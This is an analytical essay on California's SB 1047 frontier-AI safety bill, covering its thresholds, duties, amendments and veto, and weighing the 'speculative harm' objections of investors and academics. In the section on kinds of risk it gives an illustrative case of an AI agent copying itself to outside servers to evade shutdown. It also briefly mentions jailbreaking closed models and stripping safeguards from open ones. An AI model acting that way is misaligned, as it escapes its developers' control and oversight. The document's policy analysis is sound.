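# The objection that California's SB 1047 legislated against science fiction

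## What SB 1047 proposed and how the fight over it ran

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass deaths and very costly damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

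Much of the opposition amounted to the charge that Wiener was legislating against science fiction. The sober form of this charge, the speculative-harm objection, was that the bill targeted harms for which there was little or no evidence. Investors, startup accelerators, some academics and several California Democrats in Congress made some version of it.

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that back it and campaign for it. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research group that works on severe risks from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth-led AI policy group. Economic Security California Action backed the bill for different reasons. When the Assembly voted,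 its director, Teri Olle, talked about the "unchecked power" of Big Tech and the public's right to decide how the technology gets used. Three state senators, Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern, were coauthors of the bill.

### Which models it covered

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which a developer adjusts by running data through the model on thousands of chips. This training is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The smallest "computing cluster" that the bill recognised has a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, which real clusters do not reach, it would take about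 eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the 10^26 figure before Wiener's bill did, and Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted that the bill drew on concepts from the order.

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations thresholds but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

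*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's target as catastrophic harm "from AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters could cite that line as proof that no existing startup had anything to fear, while critics could read it as close to an admission that the bill regulated something hypothetical.

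### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build the capability to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, on which most of its other duties depended. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm" (defined below). The tests had to account for the possibility that someone would later modify the model, such as by removing its safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

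Companies could largely decide how to meet these duties. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written from the supporters' side, stresses that the bill prescribed no particular method of cybersecurity or shutdown. It also explains, on a point that had worried open-source developers, that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and so not to other people's copies of publicly released weights.

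Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning what a sensible person would do in the same position. The bill's supporters argue in their summary that developers already owed this care to everyone under existing law. On that view, the bill mostly spelled out an obligation that a court would otherwise have had to define after harm occurred.

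Other duties lasted as long as the model stayed in use. From 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General. Developers also had 72 hours to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident", even if no one had been hurt. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if either demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

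Developers could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it. This protection was wider than the rest of the bill because it extended to an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and the employer had broken no law.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill, and could sue for damages and for a court order to stop a violation. For a breach of the safety duties, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model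 just over the $100 million line. Separate, generally smaller penalties did not require such harm or threat, and applied to certain breaches of the whistleblower rules and to auditors and operators of computing clusters who broke their own rules under the bill.

Some provisions had little to do with catastrophe. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the Legislature provided the money.

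### The four kinds of critical harm

All of these duties concerned critical harm, which the bill divided into four kinds. A harm qualified only if a covered model, or a version derived from one, caused or materially enabled it.

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
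3. A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is comparable in severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have been in breach if its model merely repeated what a web search turns up.

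### From outline to veto

Wiener first raised the idea in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which announces planned legislation but imposes no requirements. The dates and votes for SB 1047 come from the official action history, as copied by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
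| September 2023 | Wiener outlines the legislation in SB 294 |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April to 16 May | Three Senate committees approve it: 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 and 20 June | Amendments in the Assembly |
| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee approves it, 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Assembly judiciary committee approves it, 9–1 |
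| 15 August | The Assembly appropriations committee approves it with major amendments, 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | The amended text goes into print |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it, a day before his deadline |

The bill went through ten amended versions in under seven months. Few legislators opposed it until the summer. Only one senator voted against it in May, but nine did in August, even though the text was by then milder in most respects. The public campaign against the bill had grown over those months and had evidently influenced some legislators.

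Reports of the Assembly vote differ from the official count of 48 in favour and 16 against, which the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists by name. Ghaffary (2024), in Bloomberg, and LAist, in *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*, both reported 41–9, while Senator Scott Wiener's release gave 49–15. The lower press figures probably come from a tally taken before every member had voted. Wiener's office announced the last Senate vote as 29–9, but the action history records it as 30–9.

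### What the amendments changed

Many of the best-known objections date from the spring and early summer and addressed an earlier version of the bill. *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a note from the law firm Foley & Lardner to its clients, describes an early version centered on a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably believe that its model neither had a "hazardous capability" nor came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modification. A hazardous capability was the capacity to enable the grave harms that later versions listed as critical harms. The definition of a covered model was also looser. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis from that spring, gives a definition that included models above 10^26 operations and had a second test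 for other models. By June the bill had the $100 million floor, which excluded most startups.

The August amendments came out of the appropriations committee, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that they were meant to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley.

- The legal standard dropped. In June a developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text asked for reasonable care to avoid producing one.
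- The new regulator disappeared. The June text set up a Frontier Model Division that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees. In its place the existing Government Operations Agency got a shorter list of tasks, under a nine-member board.
- Criminal liability went. The only criminal penalty in the bill had been for lying in a statement to the state, under the law of perjury.
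- Fine-tuners got their own floor of $10 million. The June text had gone by operations alone.
- Civil penalties for breaches of the safety duties shrank. The state would calculate them on computing costs, where the June version had used the whole cost of development apart from labour, and could seek them only after harm or an imminent threat.

Some of the changes made the bill stricter. As of June, outside audits were to start in 2028, but the final text moved the start to 2026. The privacy committee's staff had also described court orders against a developer as available only in response to harm or imminent danger, and the final text no longer set that condition.

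The amendments had made complaints about perjury or a new AI agency out of date by September 2024, but the speculative-harm objection still applied. They mainly changed how much care a developer owed and what happened to one that fell short. The bill kept all four kinds of critical harm, with new wording for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, so anyone who had thought those harms imaginary in May had little reason to change their mind.

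### Four kinds of risk, and the question in dispute

People on both sides often conflated existential and catastrophic risks. Both terms describe how bad a harm would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, such as from an engineered virus that leaves no survivors, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk, in general use, is a risk of grave but lesser harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts the power to a state's hospitals and kills hundreds of patients.

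"Misuse" and "loss of control" describe where a harm comes from. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system's help, such as making nerve gas with instructions from a chatbot. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the direction of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily correct. An example would be an AI agent that is told to run software tests but copies itself to outside servers, where its developer cannot switch it off. Either can lead to minor or extreme harm. A runaway agent might only run up a bill, while a person who used AI to make a sufficiently dangerous virus might cause human extinction.

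In these terms, SB 1047 was a bill about catastrophic risk. Its thresholds for harm were far below extinction, a word that appears nowhere in its text. The CBRN clause was mostly about misuse, the cyber clause covered both misuse and attacks by the model itself, and the clause on autonomous conduct was about loss of control. But people around the bill did talk about extinction. The privacy committee's staff opened their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of losing control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff then recommended the bill as a strong framework for oversight against that danger. Pluribus News also linked the bill to doomsday in its headline, *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*.

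Even the modest version of the case for the bill was about what AI might do in the future. In its findings, the Legislature described what "future development" in AI "may" make possible. AP, in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, gave the examples of a model wiping out the state's electric grid or helping to build chemical weapons, and said experts thought such things possible in the future.

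Whether SB 1047 regulated imagined harms depends partly on the bill's text and partly on what AI systems could do in 2024 and have done since. It also depends on what should count as evidence that a harm is real, and the two sides started with different standards. Requiring a completed disaster would rule out any law meant to prevent a first one, while accepting any plausible story would justify nearly any law. The dispute over the bill was about how much weight to give the evidence between these extremes: laboratory tests of what a model can do, measurements of how much it helps a would-be attacker, and incidents that stopped short of catastrophe.

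## The case made by investors, accelerators and trade groups

Technology investors and industry trade groups ran most of the organised campaign against SB 1047, but they disagreed about whether the harms the bill was meant to prevent were imaginary.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took the hardest line. On 19 June 2024 it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview in which Anjney Midha, one of its partners, described the safety concerns as "largely science fiction and theoretical" and a distraction (Midha, 2024). He thought it highly unlikely that models would make weapons of mass destruction on their own or become Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He saw models as neutral tools, like databases. Attackers might use them to work faster and on a larger scale, he argued, but their methods, such as deceptive emails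 and faked videos, were not new. He wanted the government to pursue malicious users, invest in AI for defence and put no liability on the model itself.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that calls itself center-left, agreed with him. In April it told state senators that the threats had no basis in reality. When the Assembly passed the bill in August, the group's policy director, Todd O'Boyle, said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world".

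That week the group joined six other organisations and NetChoice, another industry association, in asking Newsom to veto the bill. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had misused a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties. They wrote that the damage to California's economy was "all too real". Representative Zoe Lofgren had already drawn a similar contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website.

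Other opponents hardly discussed whether the harms were real. Y Combinator is a startup accelerator, which gives very young companies money and training in return for shares. In June it sent legislators a letter signed by more than 140 founders (Gardiner and Korte, 2024, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*). The founders objected mainly to liability for other people's misuse, the computing threshold, the shutdown requirement and vague wording, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. All four complaints could be fair even if the risk of an AI-assisted chemical attack were high.

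The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) also wrote mainly about the burdens the bill would impose. In a letter of 6 August, NVCA (2024) predicted that these would bring no matching gains in safety, and asked legislators to regulate specific high-risk uses of AI instead. Five weeks later, NVCA asked for a veto. It argued that the bill would hold back companies whose AI could protect people from "dangerous models developed elsewhere", an argument that assumes a model can be dangerous.

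Even a16z was more careful in the letter its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August. Without calling the harms fictional, a16z (2024) argued that a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit" because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements make a stronger argument than most of the groups made alone:

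1. No AI model has caused a mass-casualty event.
2. The costs of complying with the bill are certain.
3. Uncertain harms call for punishing people who misuse AI, not for regulating how companies develop it.
4. The bill therefore trades real losses for imaginary gains.

### What the lack of disasters proved

In 2024, nobody claimed that a model had caused mass casualties. That spring, Wiener also conceded to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the committee's analysis, that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities. Testing had found only warning signs that much larger models might have them.

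But the coalition had shown only that these "theoretical" harms had not happened, not that they could not happen. Wiener estimated that the largest models that spring were trained with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, so their record was weak evidence about the models the bill would govern. In its August letter, a16z counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations and cited an estimate that training computation was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would cross the bill's threshold in about a year.

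The Judiciary Committee's staff answered the Chamber of Progress differently, pointing to warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and to a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This showed that prominent researchers and the heads of leading AI companies shared the fear, but only tests of models could establish whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

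### The study on existential threat

The coalition tried to show that the harms could not happen. It quoted what it called the latest independent academic research to argue that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat to humanity. Its footnote cited the news site ScienceDaily, not the study.

Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt led the study, which examined "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear in larger models without anyone having predicted them. Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi, of the University of Bath, said in The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* that people feared models might unexpectedly acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning as they grew. The team ran experiments on language models and concluded that this fear was not valid. According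 to the University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, the researchers expected larger models to follow detailed prompts better but thought them highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. That forecast has held up poorly, since within months developers were selling models trained to reason through problems.

The researchers studied whether a model might do something dangerous that nobody had asked for, so their result would not have settled the question of misuse even if they had been right about reasoning. Someone who sets out to misuse a model does not need it to have unexpected abilities, and would probably get more help from one that follows detailed prompts well. The study did not measure how much a model could help such a person. The Bath press release included the caveat that people could still misuse the technology, but the coalition left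 it out.

The bill's critical harms were also far smaller in scale than extinction. The study was more relevant to the clause on models that act with limited human oversight, because developers can more easily control a model whose behavior they can always predict.

Tayyar Madabushi shared some of the coalition's views on policy. In Inquirer's *AI systems are not a catastrophic threat to humans*, he called it premature to regulate based on perceived existential threats, but said it was important to address misuse such as fraud and fake news.

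### How certain the costs were

A developer would certainly have had to pay for tests, audits and lawyers, even if its model turned out to be harmless. But the groups mostly stressed losses they were forecasting: less investment, fewer open-source releases and, in several letters, companies leaving California while China caught up. Neither a16z nor NVCA nor the coalition estimated what compliance would cost. NVCA did report that California's AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024 alone, but that figure reflects the size of the industry, not the cost of the bill. The coalition dismissed the harms the bill was meant to prevent because they had not happened yet, but it stated its own predictions of economic damage as fact.

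The groups also disagreed about which companies the bill would cover. Midha argued that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under it. R Street Institute's earlier *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made nearly the opposite complaint, that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation entirely. The letter had the stronger argument, because the bill had a cost threshold as well as a computing one. Cheaper computing would have taken a model of a given size out of the bill, and more startups would have come under it only if they spent more and more on training.

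a16z replied that early-stage startups already spent that much, and offered as evidence that many had raised well over $100 million. But the bill went by the cost of training a model, not by how much money a company had raised. The firm was on firmer ground when it complained that fine-tuning had no minimum cost at all, a gap that the August amendments closed with the $10 million floor.

a16z's best argument was that developers and auditors would struggle to know what the law required, because there were no standard tests for AI safety. The Judiciary Committee's staff had admitted in April that the bill's language was arguably too vague in places. A company that cannot tell what counts as reasonable care may spend too much on lawyers or delay a harmless product, even if nobody ever sues.

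However, seven leading companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their systems before release for risks such as biological and cyber threats. Much of the work the bill required would therefore not have been new to them. If companies were already doing the tests, the bill would also have added less safety. Wiener wanted to put the promises into law because he thought companies might drop them under competitive pressure.

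### Punishing misuse instead

The founders wrote that developers often cannot predict every use of their models and that responsibility should rest with those who abuse them, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). This argument is harder to dismiss than talk of Skynet because it does not depend on the harms being imaginary. Someone can believe AI will help terrorists and still think the law should target the terrorists rather than the developers. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a related argument for regulating applications in *Blenders Versus Bombs or Why California’s Proposed AI Law Is Bad for Everyone*.

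This may well be the right policy for ordinary fraud, where the police can often find the fraudster, a court can order repayment, and the prospect of prison deters others. It works much less well for the harms SB 1047 covers. Someone planning a mass killing may not expect to survive it, and an attacker in another country may be beyond the reach of a California court. No offender could pay for $500 million of damage. And if a model does the damage without a malicious user, there is no one to punish for misuse.

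Midha compared the bill to making carmakers liable for every accident involving a driver who had modified the car. Carmakers are, however, liable for their own mistakes. In a footnote to its August letter, a16z acknowledged that companies can be liable for products with design defects, but objected that this liability normally begins only when they sell or distribute the product. SB 1047 did impose duties before release, and that is a fair complaint. But the bill required developers to take reasonable care, which would not have made them responsible for every crime committed with their models.

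Existing criminal laws are also less of a substitute for the bill than a16z suggested. They forbid making a bioweapon, but they do not require a company to find out, before it releases a model, whether the model would help someone make one. Whether that requirement is worth imposing depends on how much a model can help, and the letter contained no evidence on that.

### Real losses and imaginary gains

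If the harms could not happen, any cost would be too high. If they were merely unlikely, the bill's costs would have to be compared with its benefits. If the bill would have lowered the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point, it would have saved an average of $5 million a year, and the industry could easily spend that much on audits and lawyers. The benefits would exceed those costs if the attack would do a hundred times as much damage or kill thousands of people, unless the bill would barely have reduced the risk. Neither Wiener nor the groups gave such estimates in their letters.

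Some opponents rejected the premise that the gains were imaginary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis also quotes a coalition of industry associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and therefore failed to address the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". At the same hearing, legislators considered another industry objection, that the threats had no basis in reality.

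The two objections came from different organisations, and a person could hold both, since small models might enable fraud while the disasters people fear from large ones never happen. But the objections point to different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a legislator might extend safety duties to more developers or find a better measure of risk than size, whereas Midha's position is that the law should not regulate models.

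### Wiener's reply

On 1 July, Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z in a public letter, mostly about what the bill did. He called several of the firms' statements false or misleading (Wiener, 2024), and he was right about the main ones.

- **Prison.** The founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. In August a16z answered that officers would still fear prosecution when they had to swear to judgments about uncertain risks. That might have been a reason to change the provision, and the Legislature did remove it, but it does not make the founders' claim true.
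- **Proof of safety.** Midha said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for dangerous ends. As Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, points out, the bill asked for reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Even under the early draft, developers that could not rule out a hazardous capability were still free to train the model if they put safeguards in place.
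- **Old computers.** Midha's interviewer claimed that a 1990s Macintosh had enough computing power to fall under the bill, and Midha called it a great example. They had confused a computer's speed with the total number of operations used in training. a16z itself gives the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 200,000 years.

Wiener also oversimplified when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill allowed action against an imminent threat as well.

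He said much less about whether the harms were real. He noted that Hinton and Bengio had urged policymakers to address them, and complained that neither firm had offered a realistic alternative for reducing catastrophic risk. That is a good reply to someone who accepts the risk but dislikes the bill, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks there is no risk to reduce. Midha had in fact proposed stronger defences and action against malicious users less than two weeks earlier. The firms had misdescribed the bill, but the objection that its harms were speculative did not depend on those errors.

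### Financial interests and lobbying

The opponents had money at stake and said so. a16z told Wiener that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies. About half of the companies Y Combinator was supporting were AI-related, according to Gardiner and Korte. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* adds that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI. The Chamber of Progress has corporate partners, though it says they have no vote or veto over its positions.

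a16z also campaigned hard. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, and Lovely reports that it hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. In an open letter that Fortune (2024) quotes, the firm warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and chill investment. After the veto Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, described its effort as a "winning crusade".

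These interests are a reason to check the firms' claims about their own costs, but they don't affect whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. An investor in a hundred AI companies may also know more than most legislators about how developers work.

The largest companies did not behave as if they expected to gain from the bill, which counts against Midha's claim that it was a case of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep out smaller rivals. Meta warned legislators that the bill would deter innovation, and Google said that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). When Transformer surveyed the field that summer, no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill.

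## The case made by academic critics

Some of the best-known researchers in AI opposed SB 1047 alongside the investors. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked it repeatedly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled photographs helped start the current era of AI, wrote an op-ed against it. Their arguments differed, and only some depended on the harms being imaginary.

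### Regulating the motor or the blender

Ng came closest to the speculative-harm objection. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he complained that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He was blunter in the Financial Times, saying that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks", a remark that the San Mateo Daily Journal repeats.

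Ng thought the harms were hypothetical. He also thought the law should govern particular uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, a position that could be right even if the harms were certain.

Ng illustrated the argument with an electric motor in *Blenders Versus Bombs* and again in a 2024 TIME op-ed, *The Problem With California's AI Bill*. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot control which. If the law made the manufacturer liable for the bombs, Ng argued, it would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful, and people would no longer have blenders. A regulator can instead examine the blender, work out how it might hurt someone and require a fix, and a legislature can ban some munitions outright. Ng's examples of good AI law also targeted specific uses. They were a Senate bill against non-consensual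 deepfake pornography and federal action against fake product reviews.

Suppose three people ask a general-purpose AI model how a certain virus spreads. One is a student, one is developing a vaccine and one wants to start an epidemic. Much of Ng's analogy still holds. The model's developer cannot know why each person is asking, the knowledge that would help the attacker overlaps heavily with what the vaccine researcher needs, and harmless users vastly outnumber dangerous ones. A company that builds a homework service on top of the model can block questions about growing viruses, and the law can make it responsible for blocking them.

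But the attacker doesn't need the homework service. He can use the developer's own chatbot, or download the model if the developer has published its weights. Either way, a regulator has no separate product to inspect. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* makes this point by asking what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to do massive damage.

A motor also gives every buyer only rotation, and doesn't teach anyone to build the rest of the bomb. A sufficiently capable model might supply the expertise an attacker lacks and help him work out why his first attempt failed. A developer can also question a model about viruses before release and have specialists grade the answers, whereas examining a motor tells you almost nothing about bombs. Ng, crediting the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote that safety is a property of applications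 and not of models. That may be true of safety, but what a model can explain is a property of the model, and developers can measure it.

Ng also pointed out that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model, and that users regularly tricked closed models into giving harmful answers. He correctly concluded that developers cannot guarantee safety, but the bill required only reasonable care. The same facts count against regulating applications alone, because if anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publishing it.

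The law sometimes restricts a general-purpose product because of one terrible use. Many governments control sales of ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives. But they generally introduced those controls after bombers had used it, so the example doesn't answer Ng's complaint that the harms of AI were still hypothetical.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made an argument similar to Ng's in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He thought it overkill to apply the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry. But a developer is unlikely to spend over $100 million on a model that can only write poetry, and a covered model that wrote poems would almost certainly answer questions about chemistry too.

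### Stanley's remark

Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher and former computer science professor, is the academic who sounds most like the investors making the charge. "It almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this," he said. His fuller statement, in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, shows that he was astonished that such a bill existed and was not talking about the harms. He supported thinking about the safety of any AI system, but he thought the bill was naive about what a developer could establish before training a model, and he worried that researchers would be afraid to try ideas in California.

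Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Stanley as going on to ask for a narrower bill about "specific near-term harms". Context Fund attributes that sentence to Ethan Fast of the biotechnology company VCreate. The mix-up makes Stanley seem to dismiss the bill's harms as remote.

Stanley's actual argument was a fair criticism of the early drafts, which provided for a "positive safety determination" before training. It is weaker against the final text, which required developers to assess a model only after training it.

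### LeCun's forecast

LeCun's objection was about how fast AI would improve. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. He blamed their inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be and exaggerated belief in their employers' lead.

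This claim is more useful than calling the harms science fiction, because one can check it. If progress had stalled, few models would have become dangerous enough to justify the bill. But LeCun's reasons for distrusting the employees' judgment did not apply to Hinton, who had decades of experience and no longer worked for an AI company. Lemley also called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated", arguing that people were confusing a model's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. That distinction matters less for misuse, because a model's instructions can help an attacker whether or not the model understands anything.

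### Li's op-ed

In a Fortune op-ed, Li (2024) objected mostly to the bill's side effects. She argued that developers would become defensive because they cannot predict every use of a model, that a mandatory "kill switch" would frighten open-source programmers, and that universities would suffer most. She added that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. She never called the harms science fiction, and she wrote that the bill would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", which suggests that she accepted at least some of its concerns. She also offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

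Li worried that someone might use the kill switch to delete programs that other people had downloaded and built on. The final bill did not allow for that. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Li also described the bill as covering models that met either a computing power threshold or a $100 million cost threshold, but a newly trained model had to meet both.

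She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that universities might cross it if public investment in AI grew. For the time being, the danger to universities was indirect. Students learn from companies' open models and would lose out if companies stopped releasing them. Companies could have stopped releasing the largest models, but much teaching and research did not need models of that size. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Meta's Llama 2 models, which researchers used widely, would have cost around $6 million to train at the cloud prices of early 2024.

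Yoshua Bengio (2024) replied to Li in the same magazine nine days later. He called the bill "technically sound" and thought it would encourage safety research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Li had proposed no other way to deal with mass casualties, large cyberattacks or models that commit serious crimes on their own. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus said he favoured the bill because there was no other serious proposal.

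### How to measure marginal risk

The most careful academic work on the evidence is a paper about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors published it in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced SB 1047, but they did not write it as an attack on the bill. They asked how much "marginal risk" a model adds, meaning risk beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. If a model's answer about a virus only repeats what is already on Wikipedia, it may add no risk, however alarming it looks.

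Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse, and tried them on two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or states search for weaknesses | Individuals or online groups target public figures and people they know |
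| 2. Existing risk: how bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| 3. Existing defences: what protects people now? | Companies search for flaws themselves and pay outsiders to report them | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Added risk: what do open models change? | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and there are real victims |
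| 5. Ease of defence: how well can people respond to the new risk? | Fairly well, since defenders can use AI too | Badly, since the models are already public and some run on a phone |
| 6. Uncertainty: what does the conclusion assume? | Defenders keep the better tools, and better models do not greatly favour attackers | Technical fixes cannot undo the release of existing models |

The researchers concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. This partly supports Ng, because the harm with good evidence behind it was one he wanted the law to address and SB 1047 left out. But the finding of little risk covered only one kind of cyberattack. The researchers noted that writing malicious software needed its own analysis, and their finding assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was least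 secure for the models SB 1047 was about, which were larger than any that existed.

The choice of comparison also matters. An open model may offer little more than a closed model already does, even if both offer much more than web search. If regulators compare each new model only with the last one, they could approve a long series of small increases that add up to a large one.

### Missing evidence

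Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They concluded that the studies didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, though the studies were not necessarily wrong.

Opponents of the bill could fairly cite this against anyone who claimed that researchers had demonstrated the danger, but it would not have justified calling the danger imaginary. Failing to find something is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives attackers real help. A good experiment would detect such help 80 percent of the time, and would wrongly report it 5 percent of the time when there was none. Finding nothing in that experiment would lower the chance to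 5 percent, but it stays at 20 percent if nobody runs the experiment.

For most kinds of misuse, early 2024 was closer to the second situation. Biological weapons were a partial exception, because the paper cites two studies in which language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of information. Those results were some evidence that there was no added risk, but only for the models of the time.

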